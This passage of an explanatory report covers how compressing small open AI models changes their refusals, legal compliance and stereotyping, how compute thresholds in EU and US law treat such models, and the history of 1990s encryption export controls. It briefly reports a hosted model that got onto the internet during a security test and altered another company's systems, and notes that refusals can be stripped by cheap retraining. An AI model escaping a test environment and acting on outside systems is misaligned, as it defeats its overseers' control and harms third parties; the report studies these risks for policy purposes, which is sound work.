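| Qwen3.5-4B | 8-bit | 27.0% | 70% | 1.8 | 95% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 4-bit | 14.5% | 38% | 1.5 | 79% |
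| Llama-3.2-3B | 16-bit | 31.0% | | 1.7 | |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 8-bit | 19.0% | 61% | 1.5 | 88% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 4-bit | 7.5% | 24% | 1.0 | 59% |

Every model kept a larger share of its planning ability than of its compliance. The testers conclude that compression erodes ethical safeguards faster than general reasoning. The figures lend some support to this, but the planning and compliance scales are hard to compare because a poor plan can still earn a point for sensible timing, whereas compliance with each legal limit is judged yes or no. The planning scores were also so low at 16 bits that they had little room to fall.

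All three models, each from a different developer, lost 11.5 or 12 points of compliance between 16 and 8 bits and another 11.5 to 12.5 between 8 and 4. This is odd because rounding errors are much smaller at 8 bits, so most of the loss should come in the second step. Plan quality does follow that pattern, with Qwen3.5-4B losing 0.1 points at 8 bits and a further 0.3 at 4. The compliance losses are probably not due to chance, because all three models fell at both steps. Something about the task, the software or the scoring may have contributed, as well as the size of the rounding errors.

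### Builds that keep their quality and lose their refusals

A June 2026 audit tested 51 combinations of model and format, covering six models with roughly 1 to 7 billion parameters. Nine compressed builds did at least as well as their originals on quality tests, but their refusal rates on harmful requests were 12 to 68 percentage points lower. A company that tested only quality would have approved all nine. The quality tests included summarising, writing code and answering general knowledge questions, and the safety tests covered truthfulness and stereotypes as well as refusals.

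Of the nine compressed builds whose refusals fell while their quality did not, seven were among the 11 made with AWQ or GPTQ, and two were among the 34 made with llama.cpp. Bit width may explain part of this difference, because the AWQ and GPTQ builds all had 4 bits and many of the llama.cpp builds had more. The count leaves out builds whose quality fell along with their refusals, because those losses were not hidden.

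Quality did not consistently predict safety. In each of the audit's 36 pairs of quality and safety measures, the two moved together in some models and in opposite directions in others. Neurons associated with safety had about 39% more rounding error than other neurons, but this was equally true of harmless and dangerous builds, so it did little to tell them apart.

The method used to count refusals can affect the measured refusal rate as much as compression does. For one build of Mistral 7B, a search for typical refusal phrases and a language model acting as judge gave refusal rates 65 percentage points apart. The results for the nine cases seem more reliable than that gap suggests, because a second, stronger judge relabelled 11,470 replies and agreed with the first on 89.9% of them, and none of the nine changed category. However, no person checked the labels, and the models are fairly old.

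### Shifts in opposite directions

Kaya compared compressed builds of Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B with their 16-bit originals, using the same harmful requests under two kinds of pressure meant to weaken a refusal. Most of the tests and the analysis were set in advance, in dated but private records. At 4 bits, Qwen2.5-3B produced harmful content 6.2 percentage points more often under one kind of pressure, and Llama-3.2-3B produced it 10.3 points less often under the other. Qwen3-4B showed no significant change at 4 bits, and no model did at 8 bits after Kaya corrected for the number of comparisons.

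The compressed Llama model had not become better at recognising harm, although its result looks like an improvement. It refused plain harmless requests about as often as before, but its refusal rate rose by 5.7 percentage points on harmless requests that resembled manipulative ones. Someone with a legitimate but oddly phrased question would therefore be more likely to be refused.

The more original part of the study asks whether any disturbance of this size would have had the same effect. Call the original weights W and the rounding error E, so that the 4-bit build is W + E. Kaya made other versions of each affected model to compare with it:

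- W − E, in which every error has the opposite sign
- W + ½E and W + 2E, with the same pattern of errors at half and double strength
- versions with the errors shuffled within each group of 64 weights, or replaced by random noise of the same overall size

The specific pattern of rounding errors, rather than the number of bits, determined the direction of the change. If disturbing the weights were enough to weaken refusals, the shuffled and random versions should have moved each model in the same direction as the real build. On average, they moved Qwen2.5-3B by 0.4 points and Llama-3.2-3B by −1.1, both close to zero. Reversing the errors moved each model the opposite way, though neither shift was significant alone. The effect also grew roughly in proportion to the strength of the real error.

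The evidence is clearer for Qwen than for Llama, where the shuffled errors alone produced about half of the real shift. Other tools gave different results at about the same bit width. AWQ reproduced the Qwen shift but not the Llama one, and llama.cpp's Q4_K_M format produced no significant shift in either model. The judge's verdict still changed on 15.8% of the Qwen replies and 11.5% of the Llama replies in that format, but changes in opposite directions largely cancelled out.

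A quality check can easily miss such a shift. Developers often measure compression damage by how much less probability the compressed model gives to ordinary text. In Kaya's half-strength version of Llama-3.2-3B, the probability per word fragment fell by only about half a percent, but the share of harmful requests the model answered fell by 5.8 percentage points.

These results support the June audit's finding that quality is a poor proxy for safety, but the direction of the effect differs for Llama 3.2. A GPTQ build of the 1-billion-parameter version was one of the audit's nine dangerous cases, while Kaya's GPTQ build of the 3-billion-parameter version answered harmful requests 5.2 points less often than the original. The models, prompts and software all differed, so neither result refutes the other. Kaya's exact figures also deserve some caution because the main judge was itself a 4-bit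 model. When Kaya labelled a sample of the Qwen replies by hand, the estimated increase was 19.4 points instead of 6.2, with a wide margin of error.

### Stereotypes in open-ended answers

A model can also give a prejudiced answer to an innocent question. In his essay *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship*, Ferrara (2026) gives the example of a user planning business workshops in Lisbon and Havana who asks whether to enforce a strict schedule in each city. He reports that compressed models kept refusing harmful requests and choosing the unbiased option in multiple-choice tests, but their open-ended answers included unprompted stereotypes about a quarter of the time, in all eight languages he tried.

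That figure does not show that compression caused the stereotypes. The rate stayed between about 24 and 27% across the compression levels Ferrara examined, which suggests that the models mostly produced stereotypes before they were compressed. He doubts that more compression reliably means more bias, and notes that the answer depends on which judge scores the models. He claims more firmly that the usual checks measure the wrong things.

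The paper behind the essay, Ferrara's *QuantiBias* (2026, revised on 1 December), compares compressed builds of Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma-4-31B with their full-precision originals. It also covers Bonsai-27B, the roughly one-bit model that fits on an iPhone, which its developer trained from the same Qwen model. One set of prompts gives the opening of an article that asserts a stereotype and asks the model to continue it. Another contains requests that assume some claim about a group. Ferrara counted how often a model rebutted the stereotype by challenging it, correcting it or declining to continue.

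With compression down to 4 bits per weight, the rebuttal rate stayed within 5 points of the original. At 2.8 bits and below, it fell by 25 to 54 points on the article openings in every build. The most compressed Qwen builds often repeated the prompt. Bonsai-27B kept writing and endorsed the stereotype in 28.1% of its answers, compared with 7.7% for the full-precision Qwen model, yet it still refused 98.8% of openly harmful requests. For these builds, the standard checks showed only shifts of 3 to 8 points in other behaviours, from which a developer could not have known that the rebuttal rate had fallen.

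The results support his doubt about a steady relationship fairly well. The losses appeared somewhere below 4 bits and did not build up gradually from 16, though he tested nothing between 2.8 and 4 bits. For the most compressed Gemma build, one judge found a 16.9-point rise in endorsements and the other found a 5.0-point rise. Both judges found a large rise for Bonsai-27B, but its extra training may have contributed as well as its low precision. All of these models have at least 27 billion parameters, so a 4-billion-parameter model might start losing its rebuttals at a higher precision.

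### Are 8-bit builds safe?

The findings conflict most clearly at 8 bits, because the law-of-war test and Kaya's study both include Llama-3.2-3B. The model's compliance fell from 31 points to 19 in the law-of-war test, but in Kaya's study the 8-bit version behaved like the original, apart from changes that cancelled each other out.

Most of the other evidence suggests that compression leaves a model's behaviour stable. Hua and colleagues found four to six times as many changed answers at 4 bits as at 8. *AgentProv* (2026) presents a method for detecting whether a company secretly serves a different model from the one it advertises, based on how the model uses software tools. That method and two rival methods could not distinguish 8-bit versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B from the originals. At 4 bits, all three flagged the Llama version, but only the two rival methods flagged the Qwen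 version.

*Q-resafe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), however, found that compression made a model comply with more harmful requests. Under a test designed to weaken refusals, Llama-2-7B answered 29.8% of harmful requests at full precision, 39.1% in an 8-bit AWQ build and 42.4% in a 4-bit one, while its general quality barely changed. The paper also tested methods that combine rounding with further training. With one of these, QLoRA, the model answered about 42% of harmful requests at both 8 and 4 bits, even though the training data were harmless. Because halving the bits made so little difference, the extra training is a more likely cause of that loss than the rounding.

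Differences between the tasks could explain part of the disagreement. A muddled plan fails the law-of-war test, while a muddled reply to a harmful request may count as harmless. The small models could barely manage the military task at 16 bits, so slight damage might have been enough to remove that ability. However, at 8 bits Qwen3.5-4B's compliance fell by almost a third while the quality of its plans hardly fell, which counts against this explanation.

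The software is another possible explanation. Kaya did not test bitsandbytes, the library that the law-of-war testers used. Its usual 8-bit mode rounds intermediate results as well as the stored weights, which might do extra damage. However, Al Hakim and colleagues appear to have included the same 8-bit method in their fairness tests, and it barely changed most scores for three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Those tests used fixed options and classification, so they do not rule out a larger effect on long written plans.

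Judges' scores can also mislead, particularly when compression damages a model's writing. *Jagged Robustness* (Agnihotri, Xu and Vath, 2026) tested Qwen3-1.7B on unsafe requests. A language model judged that it fulfilled 56.7% of them at 16 bits and 77.6% in one 4-bit build. But the researchers classed 42% of that build's replies as incoherent because they were so repetitive. At least about 20% of all its replies were therefore counted as both incoherent and harmful, enough to account for nearly the whole rise. Similarly, one of Ferrara's two judges mistook dozens of replies that repeated the prompt for endorsements of a stereotype, though the other did not. In the law-of-war test, the judges might have been harsher on clumsier plans, though the checklists should have limited this.

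None of these explanations accounts for everything. Kaya's shifts grew roughly in proportion to the rounding error. If that held for the smaller errors at 8 bits, Llama's shift would fall from about 10 points to less than one. But in the law-of-war test, half of the same model's total loss had already occurred by 8 bits. Those 8-bit losses look like an outlier, and a regulator should not rely on them until the test is repeated. Running the same 8-bit files through both tasks, using two different tools and lawyers who do not know which build produced each plan, would show whether the task, the software or the judges were responsible.

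### Size and bit width as substitutes for testing

8 bits is still the better choice for a deployer with enough memory, and Kaya recommends it. But phones have little memory to spare, and using 8 bits does not guarantee the same behavior. In Kaya's study, most replies changed at 8 bits, and so did the verdict on 3 to 10% of them, even though the overall rate held steady.

A law could not safely use bit width as a cutoff. A rule that allowed every build of 4 bits or more would have approved the seven AWQ and GPTQ builds that lost their refusals in the June audit, while a ban on 4-bit builds would block the Q4_K_M files that showed no overall shift in Kaya's tests. Parameter count is not a reliable cutoff either. Hua and colleagues found that larger models, at least up to 14 billion parameters, were not consistently more resistant to these changes. A developer's safety report on the 16-bit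 model also does not show how the compressed file on a customer's phone behaves, which is why Ferrara wants evaluations to state the precision they used.

The compressed build that people will run needs its own test, preferably a comparison with the original model on the same prompts. An average refusal rate is too crude, so testers need to count changes from refusal to compliance and the reverse, separate incoherent replies from refusals, and include harmless requests and open-ended questions. They also need to test in the languages that customers speak, because Al Hakim and colleagues found that safety deteriorated more in languages other than English.

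Such testing is affordable for small models. The June audit took about 150 hours of graphics-processor time, or roughly three hours per build, and $25 in fees for the second judge. The audit also produced a quick screen based on changes in how a model words its refusals. The screen flagged all nine dangerous builds and a borderline one, and cleared 23 of the 45 compressed builds. However, it was tuned on those same builds and may do worse on others.

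## How do laws based on training compute treat small open models?

Training a 4-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens (words and word fragments) takes about 3.6 × 10^23 operations. The European Union normally requires safety testing starting at 10^25 operations, and California's law on the most advanced models starts at 10^26. A model small enough to run on a phone is far below both thresholds, regardless of how often it breaks rules in use.

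### Why legislators chose compute

Legislators wanted a test that developers could apply before releasing a model. The European Commission, which enforces the AI Act's rules on models, explains the EU's reasoning in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). It concluded that it could not draw up a precise list of the abilities that make a model general-purpose. Training compute combines the number of parameters and the amount of training data in one figure, which developers can estimate fairly easily. Developers also reserve computing power in advance, so they can usually tell before training ends whether a model will pass 10^25 operations. If it will, they must notify the Commission within two weeks of finding out.

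Compute also roughly correlates with capability, because models with more parameters and more training data tend to perform better. The Commission calls compute an imperfect proxy and may also use benchmarks in future.

For most language models, a rule of thumb gives the figure:

C ≈ 6ND

C is the training compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. For each token, the model uses each parameter in about two operations (a multiplication and an addition) to make its prediction, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. For the model above:

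6 × (4 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 3.6 × 10^23

The table compares this model with the main legal thresholds. The last column shows how many parameters a model trained on the same data would need to reach each one.

| Rule | Threshold (operations) | The 4-billion-parameter model | Parameters needed at 15 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose model | 10^23 | 3.6 times above | 1.1 billion |
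| EU, systemic risk | 10^25 | 28 times below | 111 billion |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 | 278 times below | 1.1 trillion |

More data alone would be unlikely to push a model this small over the higher thresholds. It would need about 417 trillion tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP, while the most heavily trained small models among the Commission's examples used 36 trillion. SB 53, signed in September 2025, counts compute from later fine-tuning as well as the original training run, but fine-tuning a small model adds little. The law's heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

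Training compute is a poor measure of size among small models. One of the Commission's examples has 3.8 billion parameters and took 7.5 × 10^22 operations to train, which puts it below the general-purpose threshold. Another has 600 million parameters but trained on so much more data that it took 1.3 × 10^23 operations, which puts it above the threshold. The 3.8-billion-parameter example matches the published size and amount of training data of the original Phi-3 Mini, one of the small models in the law-of-war test.

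### What EU law asks of a small open model

The Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose if it can generate language and was trained with more than 10^23 operations. It chose this figure because developers typically use about that much compute to train a billion-parameter model on a large amount of data. Its draft had proposed 10^22, and the law firm Freshfields observed that the higher figure would cover fewer models than expected. The threshold is only indicative. A model that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose even if it exceeds the threshold, and an unusually versatile model may qualify with less compute. The Commission enforces the law based on its guidelines, but they do not bind the courts.

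The developer of a general-purpose model normally has to do five things:

- keep technical documentation for the authorities, including how it tested the model and what it found
- give companies that build on the model information about its capabilities and limitations
- have a policy for complying with copyright law
- publish a summary of the training data
- appoint a representative in the EU, if it is based elsewhere

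Releasing a model as open source removes the first, second and last of these duties, unless the model poses a systemic risk. To qualify, the developer must publish the weights and information on the model's architecture and use, and must not charge for the model. The licence must let anyone use, change and redistribute it. A research-only licence does not qualify, nor does one that requires large companies to seek separate permission once they pass a certain number of users. Meta's Llama licences contain such a condition, so a model can be downloadable without qualifying. The licence may restrict uses that pose a significant risk to safety or fundamental rights.

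The developer of a qualifying 4-billion-parameter model must therefore provide only a copyright policy and a summary of the training data. Neither would help a clinic find out whether the model respects a privacy rule. The exemption exists partly because an open release is considered transparent already. But the European Commission keeps the two remaining duties because publishing the weights does not necessarily reveal what data went into the model or whether the developer respected copyright. The same argument applies to test results, which the exemption lets the developer withhold. Finding out how often the model will break a rule requires testing it, and the developer may be the only one who has done so.

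Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Commission's AI Office sent developers their first formal questions on 24 August. Models on the EU market before August 2025, such as the 2024 versions of Llama and Phi in the law-of-war test, have until August 2027 to comply.

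### What changes at 10^25

The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has capabilities matching those of the most advanced models and therefore poses a systemic risk. Its developer must evaluate it, including with adversarial tests, reduce the risks found, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. All of these duties also apply to open-source developers.

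A developer can try to show that its model is less capable than the threshold implies. It cannot avoid the classification by showing that its safeguards work well, because the European Commission treats safeguards as a way of meeting the duties. Whether a model has these duties therefore depends on what it could do rather than on how well it complies in ordinary use.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It would struggle to justify designating a small, weak model merely because it was popular, even if the model were installed on hundreds of millions of phones, because the AI Act defines systemic risk as risk specific to the capabilities of advanced models.

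### Modified, compressed and distilled copies

Many people run small models that someone other than the original developer has modified. The European Commission treats the modifier as the provider of a new model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the modifier cannot find out or estimate that figure, the cutoff is instead a third of the relevant threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^22 operations for an ordinary general-purpose model.

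For the example model, the one-third threshold is 1.2 × 10^23 operations, equivalent to retraining it on 5 trillion tokens. Removing its refusals would take far less. Retraining on 10 million tokens uses 2.4 × 10^17 operations, or 1/500,000 of the threshold. The European Commission's *General FAQ* presents the high threshold as a benefit, since most people who adapt a model will have no provider's duties. Those who exceed it have to document only what they changed.

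A relative threshold is fairer to people who modify small models than a fixed one, because the same retraining takes less compute on a smaller model. But because it measures effort, it can miss easy modifications that do a lot of damage. Rounding weights to 4 bits with AWQ or GPTQ involves no training run, yet seven of the builds that lost their refusals in the June audit were made with those two tools. Someone who publishes such a build would almost certainly not become its provider. If the original developer makes the build, the Commission counts it as part of the same model, so any documentation has to cover it, but the law waives most of that documentation for small open-source models.

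Distillation raises a different problem, because a student model can acquire some of the abilities of a teacher that took far more compute to train. For the systemic-risk threshold, the European Commission excludes the compute used to train the teacher but counts the compute used to generate private training data for the student with the teacher, including any text the developer later discarded. If the developer publishes that data, the compute used to generate it no longer counts. If a developer starts from existing weights, the compute used to train those weights counts.

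If a teacher model with 400 billion parameters generates 1 trillion tokens of private training data, it uses 8 × 10^23 operations, at two per parameter per token. Adding the student's 3.6 × 10^23 gives about 1.2 × 10^24, roughly three times the student's figure alone but well below the 10^25 threshold. A distilled phone model would rarely reach that threshold, even counting the teacher's compute.

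The rules are less clear when a company distils a small model from its own systemic-risk model. The Commission counts everything a developer does after the main training run as part of the same model's life, and names distillation as one technique that blurs the boundary. On a broad reading, the duties that apply to the large model would also cover the small one. But a distilled model has its own weights and may have had its own training run, so the company could argue that it is a separate model below the threshold.

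### Federal proposals in the United States

Congress has not passed a comparable federal law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three proposals that were before Congress on 4 December 2026. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

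Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is less prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. Both rely on independent organisations for testing. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that affect third parties. Most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

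Two federal proposals focus on the most advanced models but use spending or capability, rather than compute, to decide what they cover. The original FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, tied coverage to how much a developer spends on AI research and development. Scott Franklin, one of its Republican sponsors, said it would affect only the few companies building the most powerful models (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). A separate Senate draft would require developers to design against catastrophic risks, but only for models with the most advanced capabilities (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Both proposals would still leave out a typical phone model, particularly one from a small company.

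The Trump administration also runs a voluntary safety review for frontier models. In August, Hess (2026) reported in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* that the review exempts open-weight models made by American companies, and that the White House had no plans to publish the rules. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, understands the exemption to include Chinese models too. The exemption's exact scope is uncertain because the rules are unpublished.

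The exemption probably changes little for small models, since a review of frontier models would not have covered them anyway. It matters for large open models, the ones a compute threshold might cover. MacCarthy gives the example of Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a hosted model that got onto the internet during a security test and altered another company's systems. Meta plans to release the weights of version 1.2, and he sees no reason why releasing them should exempt the new version from the same testing.

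Users can remove an open model's safeguards, sometimes within minutes, so a common objection is that testing those safeguards is pointless. MacCarthy replies that people can also strip safeguards from closed models by fine-tuning or distilling them. He understates the difference, because the company hosting a closed model can cut off a customer who tries. His argument is stronger for users like the café owner, who would leave the safeguards in place and benefit from any improvements made because of testing before release. MacCarthy also wants the government to ban models that fail, which raises a separate question of whether it can restrict published weights at all.

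### Would a lower threshold help?

Lowering the thresholds enough to cover small models would also bring in many larger ones. To include the 4-billion-parameter example, the EU would have to cut its systemic-risk threshold from 10^25 operations to below 3.6 × 10^23. The duties would then also apply to one of the Commission's examples with just 1 billion parameters, which took 6.5 × 10^23 operations to train, and to most models between these and the frontier. Covering the 3.8-billion-parameter example as well would take a threshold below 7.5 × 10^22, a level at which the Commission does not normally regard a model as general-purpose.

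The duties would also suit small open models poorly. Protecting weights from theft makes no sense when anyone can download them. Evaluation would be more useful, but the law requires evaluations for systemic risks, and a model could pass them all and still write unlawful job advertisements. A lower compute threshold also would not separate models that follow rules from those that do not, because models of the same size can behave very differently, as the two MiniCPM versions did.

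Any fixed compute threshold would also go out of date. Puri found that the model size needed for a given score fell tenfold in a year, based on more than 5,000 open models tested on six benchmarks. The training compute needed may have fallen less, because developers now train small models on much more data, but it probably fell too. Legislators would have to keep lowering the threshold to keep covering models of a given ability.

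The EU's threshold is also under pressure to rise, because large models use ever more compute. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would soon pass 10^25 FLOP, and that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the figure, which dates from 2023. The threshold may need to rise to keep covering only a handful of exceptional models, but it would have to fall to cover small ones.

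Puri's further objection concerns the compute needed to run models. He reports that five ordinary business and research tasks each needed more compute than any of his simulated campaigns of fraud, disinformation and sexual extortion. If so, a limit strict enough to stop the campaigns would also stop the legitimate work. The table gives his estimates for the ordinary tasks. For the botnet figure, he assumes 50,000 to 100,000 posts of 50 to 100 tokens each, written by a model with 2 to 30 billion parameters at two operations per parameter per token.

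| Task | Trillions of operations |
|---|---|
| Transcribing a 20-seat call centre's calls for 8 hours | 10 to 100 |
| Screening 1,000 employees' email for phishing for 8 hours | 100 to 1,000 |
| Writing the posts for a disinformation botnet | 10,000 to 600,000 |
| Recognising objects for a self-driving car for 4 hours | 10,000 to 100,000 |
| Predicting the structure of 559 proteins | 100,000 to 1 million |
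| Training a recommendation system once | 1 million to 10 million |

These figures do not support the claim that every ordinary task needs more compute. The smallest botnet takes more compute than the call centre or the email screening. The email estimate looks too low, because Puri's inputs multiply to 10 million tokens and he used 800,000, but correcting it would only raise it to the level of the smallest botnet. The estimates for the protein and self-driving tasks overlap with those for the botnet, and only the recommendation system clearly needs more.

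His practical conclusion still holds, because the overlap is large enough that no cap on computing power could stop the botnet without also stopping much ordinary research. This is good evidence against trying to control small models by restricting access to chips. It is much weaker evidence against lowering the threshold for training, which would place duties only on developers and leave people free to run whatever they liked. The case against a lower threshold is that compute corresponds poorly to compliance.

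### What the thresholds were meant to do

Defenders of compute thresholds can fairly reply that nobody designed them to make models follow everyday rules. The EU's threshold is meant to identify models whose capabilities rival the best in existence, and the American proposals concentrate on catastrophic harm. For that purpose, a cheap, early and slightly crude filter is reasonable. Authorities learn about a powerful model before its release, and thousands of small developers avoid the cost of evaluations designed for the frontier. A model on a phone that overlooks age discrimination does not show that the filter has failed.

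On this view, ordinary law and rules on how people use AI should govern everyday compliance. The AI Act has such rules, including duties on deployers, but not all of them are in force. Amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026, included in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, postponed the obligations for high-risk AI systems. The gap for small models therefore comes more from having too few rules in force below the compute threshold than from setting the threshold too high.

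The defence also depends on catastrophic capability remaining expensive to train. Puri accepts that limits on compute can restrain harms that grow with scale, such as drone swarms or mass surveillance, but notes that a person designing a deadly pathogen might need very little compute. If small models gain such abilities, the thresholds will miss the danger they were meant to catch. The Commission can adjust the EU figure as training becomes more efficient, and can designate a dangerous model that falls below it. Designation would put duties on the developer, but it would not recall copies that people had already downloaded.

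## What did export controls on cryptography achieve?

For most of the 1990s, American companies could sell strong encryption at home but usually had to weaken it to 40-bit keys for foreign customers. Because this limit was numerical, the controls are a close precedent for rules that sort AI models by size. The controls delayed strong encryption in ordinary products by several years but did not keep the underlying code inside the United States. The weak versions companies built to comply still left websites open to attack in 2015.

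### Encryption as a munition

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. The US government put most encryption products on its Munitions List, so companies needed the State Department's approval to export them, but not to import them. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a study for Congress, gives two reasons for the controls. Officials wanted to delay the spread of strong encryption because it would stop intelligence agencies from reading foreign messages, though they accepted that the agencies would lose some of this ability in the long run. They also wanted to know what companies were building, which licence applications described in detail.

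Until 1983 every export needed its own licence. The government then relaxed the rules in stages, and in 1992 reached an agreement with a trade group, the Software Publishers Association. The agreement let mass-market programs that used either of two named ciphers with 40-bit keys move to the Commerce Department's more lenient list, where a product needed only one government review. The public keys that two computers use to set up a connection could be at most 512 bits long, and programs had to prevent users from changing the encryption or lengthening the keys. Source code, the form of a program that people write and read, generally stayed on the Munitions List because it is easier to modify than the finished program.

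To check a product, the State Department sent the company test data and a key. The company encrypted the data, and the product passed if the result matched the known correct answer.

### PGP, Clipper and the 1996 bargain

In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon spread abroad over the internet. Federal prosecutors investigated him for about three years and dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him. By then MIT Press had published PGP's source code as a book. In 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned thousands of printed pages of a later version and turned them back into a working program.

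In April 1993 the government proposed a compromise, the Clipper chip. The National Security Agency (NSA) designed it to encrypt telephone calls with an 80-bit key, far stronger than the export limit. Two government agencies would each hold half of the information needed to unlock a chip, and investigators with legal authority could obtain both halves. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that users could disable the government's access and keep the encryption. Few people bought Clipper phones, and foreign customers had especially little reason to want a phone that the US government could unlock.

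The Clinton administration then used the export rules to pursue the same goal. In November 1996 it moved export control of all encryption except military products to the Commerce Department. The White House (1996) cited the growing civilian use of encryption and the market's importance to the American economy. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996) let companies export 56-bit products until the end of 1998 if they committed to building or selling products with "key recovery", which would let officials with legal authority read a user's messages without the user knowing. Companies had to renew their permission every six months by showing that they were keeping to their key-recovery plans.

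The same rules exempted printed source code but controlled the identical code on a disk or online. President Clinton (1996), in *Administration of Export Controls on Encryption Products*, justified controlling software because of its "functional capacity" rather than any information it might convey. He also said that exports could do harm even if comparable foreign products were available, and exempted encryption from the usual duty to consider such products. Foreign alternatives included a free encryption library that Eric Young, a programmer in Australia, began writing in 1995. It later became OpenSSL, which much of the web still uses. Congress has since changed its approach. A 2018 law tells regulators to weigh foreign development of an emerging technology and whether a control would limit its spread (Cremean, 2025, *AI Export Controls*).

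### How a 40-bit limit aged

A key of n bits has 2^n possible values. An attacker with no better method can try them one by one, and on average will find the right one about halfway through. Each extra bit doubles the number of values to try, so a 56-bit key has 2^16, or 65,536, times as many as a 40-bit key.

Researchers nevertheless broke both 40-bit and 56-bit keys in public within a few years. In August 1995 Damien Doligez, a French researcher, took eight days to find a 40-bit key from the exported version of Netscape's web browser, using about 120 workstations and a few larger computers. In June 1997, less than six months after the 56-bit rule took effect, thousands of volunteers found a 56-bit key by dividing the search among their computers. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for under $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in 56 hours.

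That machine tested about 90 billion keys a second. The table shows how long a search at that speed would take.

| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try all of them |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 × 10^12 | 12 seconds |
| 56 bits | 7.2 × 10^16 | 9 days |
| 64 bits | 1.8 × 10^19 | 6.5 years |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10^38 | 10^20 years |

Volunteers publicly broke a 56-bit key less than two years after Doligez broke a 40-bit one because they had far more computers than he had. If the computing power that a dollar buys doubles every 18 months, the 16 doublings needed to offset the 16 extra bits would take 24 years. A legislator can roughly forecast the price of computing, but forecasting how much of it an attacker will assemble is much harder. An intelligence agency could also have broken keys of either length earlier in secret.

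Tech Monitor reported that the National Research Council's committee had recommended making 56-bit products easy to export and then raising the limit periodically. That would have helped with new products, but it would not have protected messages that someone had recorded under the old limit and could decrypt years later. The EU's compute threshold also becomes outdated, though the difficulty there is keeping the rule aimed at the right models.

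### Is code speech?

Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption method he called Snuffle. Export rules controlled encryption but not hash functions, which turn data into a short, fixed-length code. Bernstein thought this distinction absurd, and Snuffle turned a hash function into an encryption system. The State Department told him that he needed a licence to publish his paper, source code or instructions in English. It withdrew the claim about the paper only after he sued.

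In May 1999, two of three Ninth Circuit judges sided with Bernstein in *Bernstein v. USDOJ*. They treated source code as expression because cryptographers use it to convey ideas precisely, much as mathematicians use equations. The government argued that code is different because it can also control a computer. The majority replied that a practical function does not remove constitutional protection.

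After deciding that the code was speech, the judges asked whether the government could require a licence before publication. American courts are especially suspicious of such requirements and expect strict safeguards, but the export rules had few. Officials could refuse a licence on broad grounds of national security or foreign policy, the 90-day deadline no longer applied once they referred a case to the President, and no court could review the final decision.

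The majority stressed that its ruling was narrow. It did not decide that all software is expressive, and it took no position on object code, the form that a computer runs directly. Judge Nelson dissented because he thought source code was mostly a tool. He argued that most people download encryption code to protect their messages, not to discuss the method, so Bernstein should have challenged how the rules applied to him rather than the rules as a whole.

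The victory did not last, because the Ninth Circuit's September 1999 order in *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* withdrew the opinion so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case. The government then relaxed its rules, and the case ended in 2003 without another appeal ruling. The trial court's decisions in Bernstein's favour remain, but other courts do not have to follow them. Middle Tennessee State University's *Bernstein v. United States Department of State* calls the 1997 decision the leading case on encryption and free speech. That decision changed little in practice at the time, because the judge suspended her order during the appeal, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*.

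The stronger precedent comes from Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio who wanted to post encryption programs on his course website. Officials told him that he could export a printed chapter of his textbook without a licence but might need one for the same chapter in electronic form. The trial court ruled against him, but the Sixth Circuit reversed that decision in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) and held that the First Amendment protects source code. Courts can still consider what a program does when they decide whether a restriction is justified. The government would have to show that the harm is real and that the restriction would directly reduce it. The judges accepted that national security can outweigh free speech, and sent the case back to the trial court to consider the new, looser rules.

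*Junger* therefore establishes that source code is protected speech in the four states that the Sixth Circuit covers, though the government may still be able to restrict it. In 2001 another federal appeal court, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, agreed that code is speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs. The courts made the encryption controls harder to defend but did not strike them down, and the government gave most of them up before any appeal ruling took lasting effect. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) notes that it remains unclear whether model weights count as speech at all.

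### What changed in 2000

On 14 January 2000 the US government stopped using key length as the main test for encryption exports. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) let companies export encryption of any strength to customers other than governments, usually after a technical review. Companies could also export widely sold retail products to governments. Exports to seven countries that the US government accused of supporting terrorism remained banned.

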